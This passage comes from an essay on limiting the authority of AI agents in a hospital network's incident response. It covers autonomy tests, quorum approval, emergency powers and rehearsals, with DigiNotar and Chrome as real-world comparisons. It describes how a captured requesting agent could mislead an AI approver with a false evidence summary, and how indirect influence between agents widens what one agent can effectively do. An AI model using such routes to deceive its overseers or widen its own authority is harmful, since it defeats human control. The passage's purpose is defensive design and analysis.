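The hospitals' design fails the first condition if θ and τ are both 0.5. The correlator is only permitted to write warnings, but the responders read them along with data from their own hospitals, so there is an arrow from the correlator to each responder. The correlator's effective autonomy therefore includes isolating machines in all twenty hospitals, and two such actions can be 0.875 apart. A review of each permission separately would probably have passed the correlator as harmless.

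But the test exaggerates the danger. It counts everything a responder is permitted to do as something the correlator could make it do, when a warning alone can close only the gateway. It also leaves out the type of action and how long it lasts, so isolating a server for an hour counts the same as erasing it. The hospitals could reasonably make an exception for the gateways, as long as they confirm by testing that the responders do nothing more in response to a warning alone.

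The conditions on collusion are more useful for checking the quorum. Suppose the hospitals add an AI approver, and when the responder requests permission to erase a machine, the approver reads the responder's summary of the evidence. An intruder who captures the responder can get the approval by writing a misleading summary. Parisel's worked example includes a similar pair. Both agents have an effective autonomy of about 0.22, well below the limit of 0.5, but the pair fails because the agent that makes the request also writes the evidence. The hospitals' approver should get its evidence from the detector and check it against the record keeper's hashes.

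Taken literally, this condition would rule out many ordinary approvals, because every approver has to read the request. Parisel therefore treats a failure as a reason for people to review the arrangement, not as proof that an attack is possible. The example company is invented, so nobody knows yet how many false alarms the test would raise in a real one. The test's results also depend on people drawing the tree correctly and choosing sensible values for θ and τ.

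### When an emergency suspends the limits

At 02:20, with agents in four hospitals, a health minister might order the hospitals to give the correlator direct control of every responder. The order would achieve little, because the gateways have already been closed for ten minutes. But the minister may not know that, and few officials want to explain later why they left a limit in place during an attack.

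Limits can also erode without an emergency. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments and kept its certificate servers in a secure room, but many firewall exceptions let traffic pass between segments. Staff had to insert a smartcard to activate a signing key. But some servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key. Fox-IT concludes that the intruder may have been able to use these keys. Leaving a key active saves staff a trip to the secure room but removes most of the smartcard's protection.

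The hospitals can decide in advance what an emergency power may do and when it ends. The quorum might let the correlator isolate any infected machine for four hours, after which the responders would stop accepting its commands unless the quorum voted again. The software should enforce the deadline, since a tired official may forget to. Designers also have to choose carefully what expires. When an emergency power ends, the extra authority should expire but the protection should remain. Chrome, by contrast, lets a protection expire. It stops requiring receipts if its list of logs is more than 70 days old, partly so that old copies of the browser don't reject certificates from new logs.

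Separate control of updates makes it harder to suspend the limits impulsively. If the responders contain no hidden setting that gives the correlator control of them, the minister needs a new version of the software to do it, and the update board has to approve that version. The minister might pressure the board or change the law, but this takes longer than ringing one administrator, and each hospital still has to install the new version. If five refuse, the correlator gains control of the responders in fifteen hospitals instead of twenty. The board could also delay an urgent repair, so it needs members on call.

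People are also less likely to abandon a limit if they have practised working within it. Chrome's team has announced that it will temporarily break its log list, which will disrupt applications that still depend on it and haven't prepared. The hospitals could likewise switch off one component at a time: the correlator for a morning, then the record keeper, then two of the five approvers. They should start with one hospital and keep extra staff on duty, because a rehearsal can cause a real outage.

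Regular rehearsals also find parts that have stopped working without anyone noticing. On average, such a part stays broken for half the interval between tests, which is six months with yearly tests and about two weeks with monthly ones. Rehearsals also show how long people take to respond. If the approvers need 90 minutes, the hospitals can extend the isolation period from one hour to two before an attack, rather than abandon the quorum during the attack.
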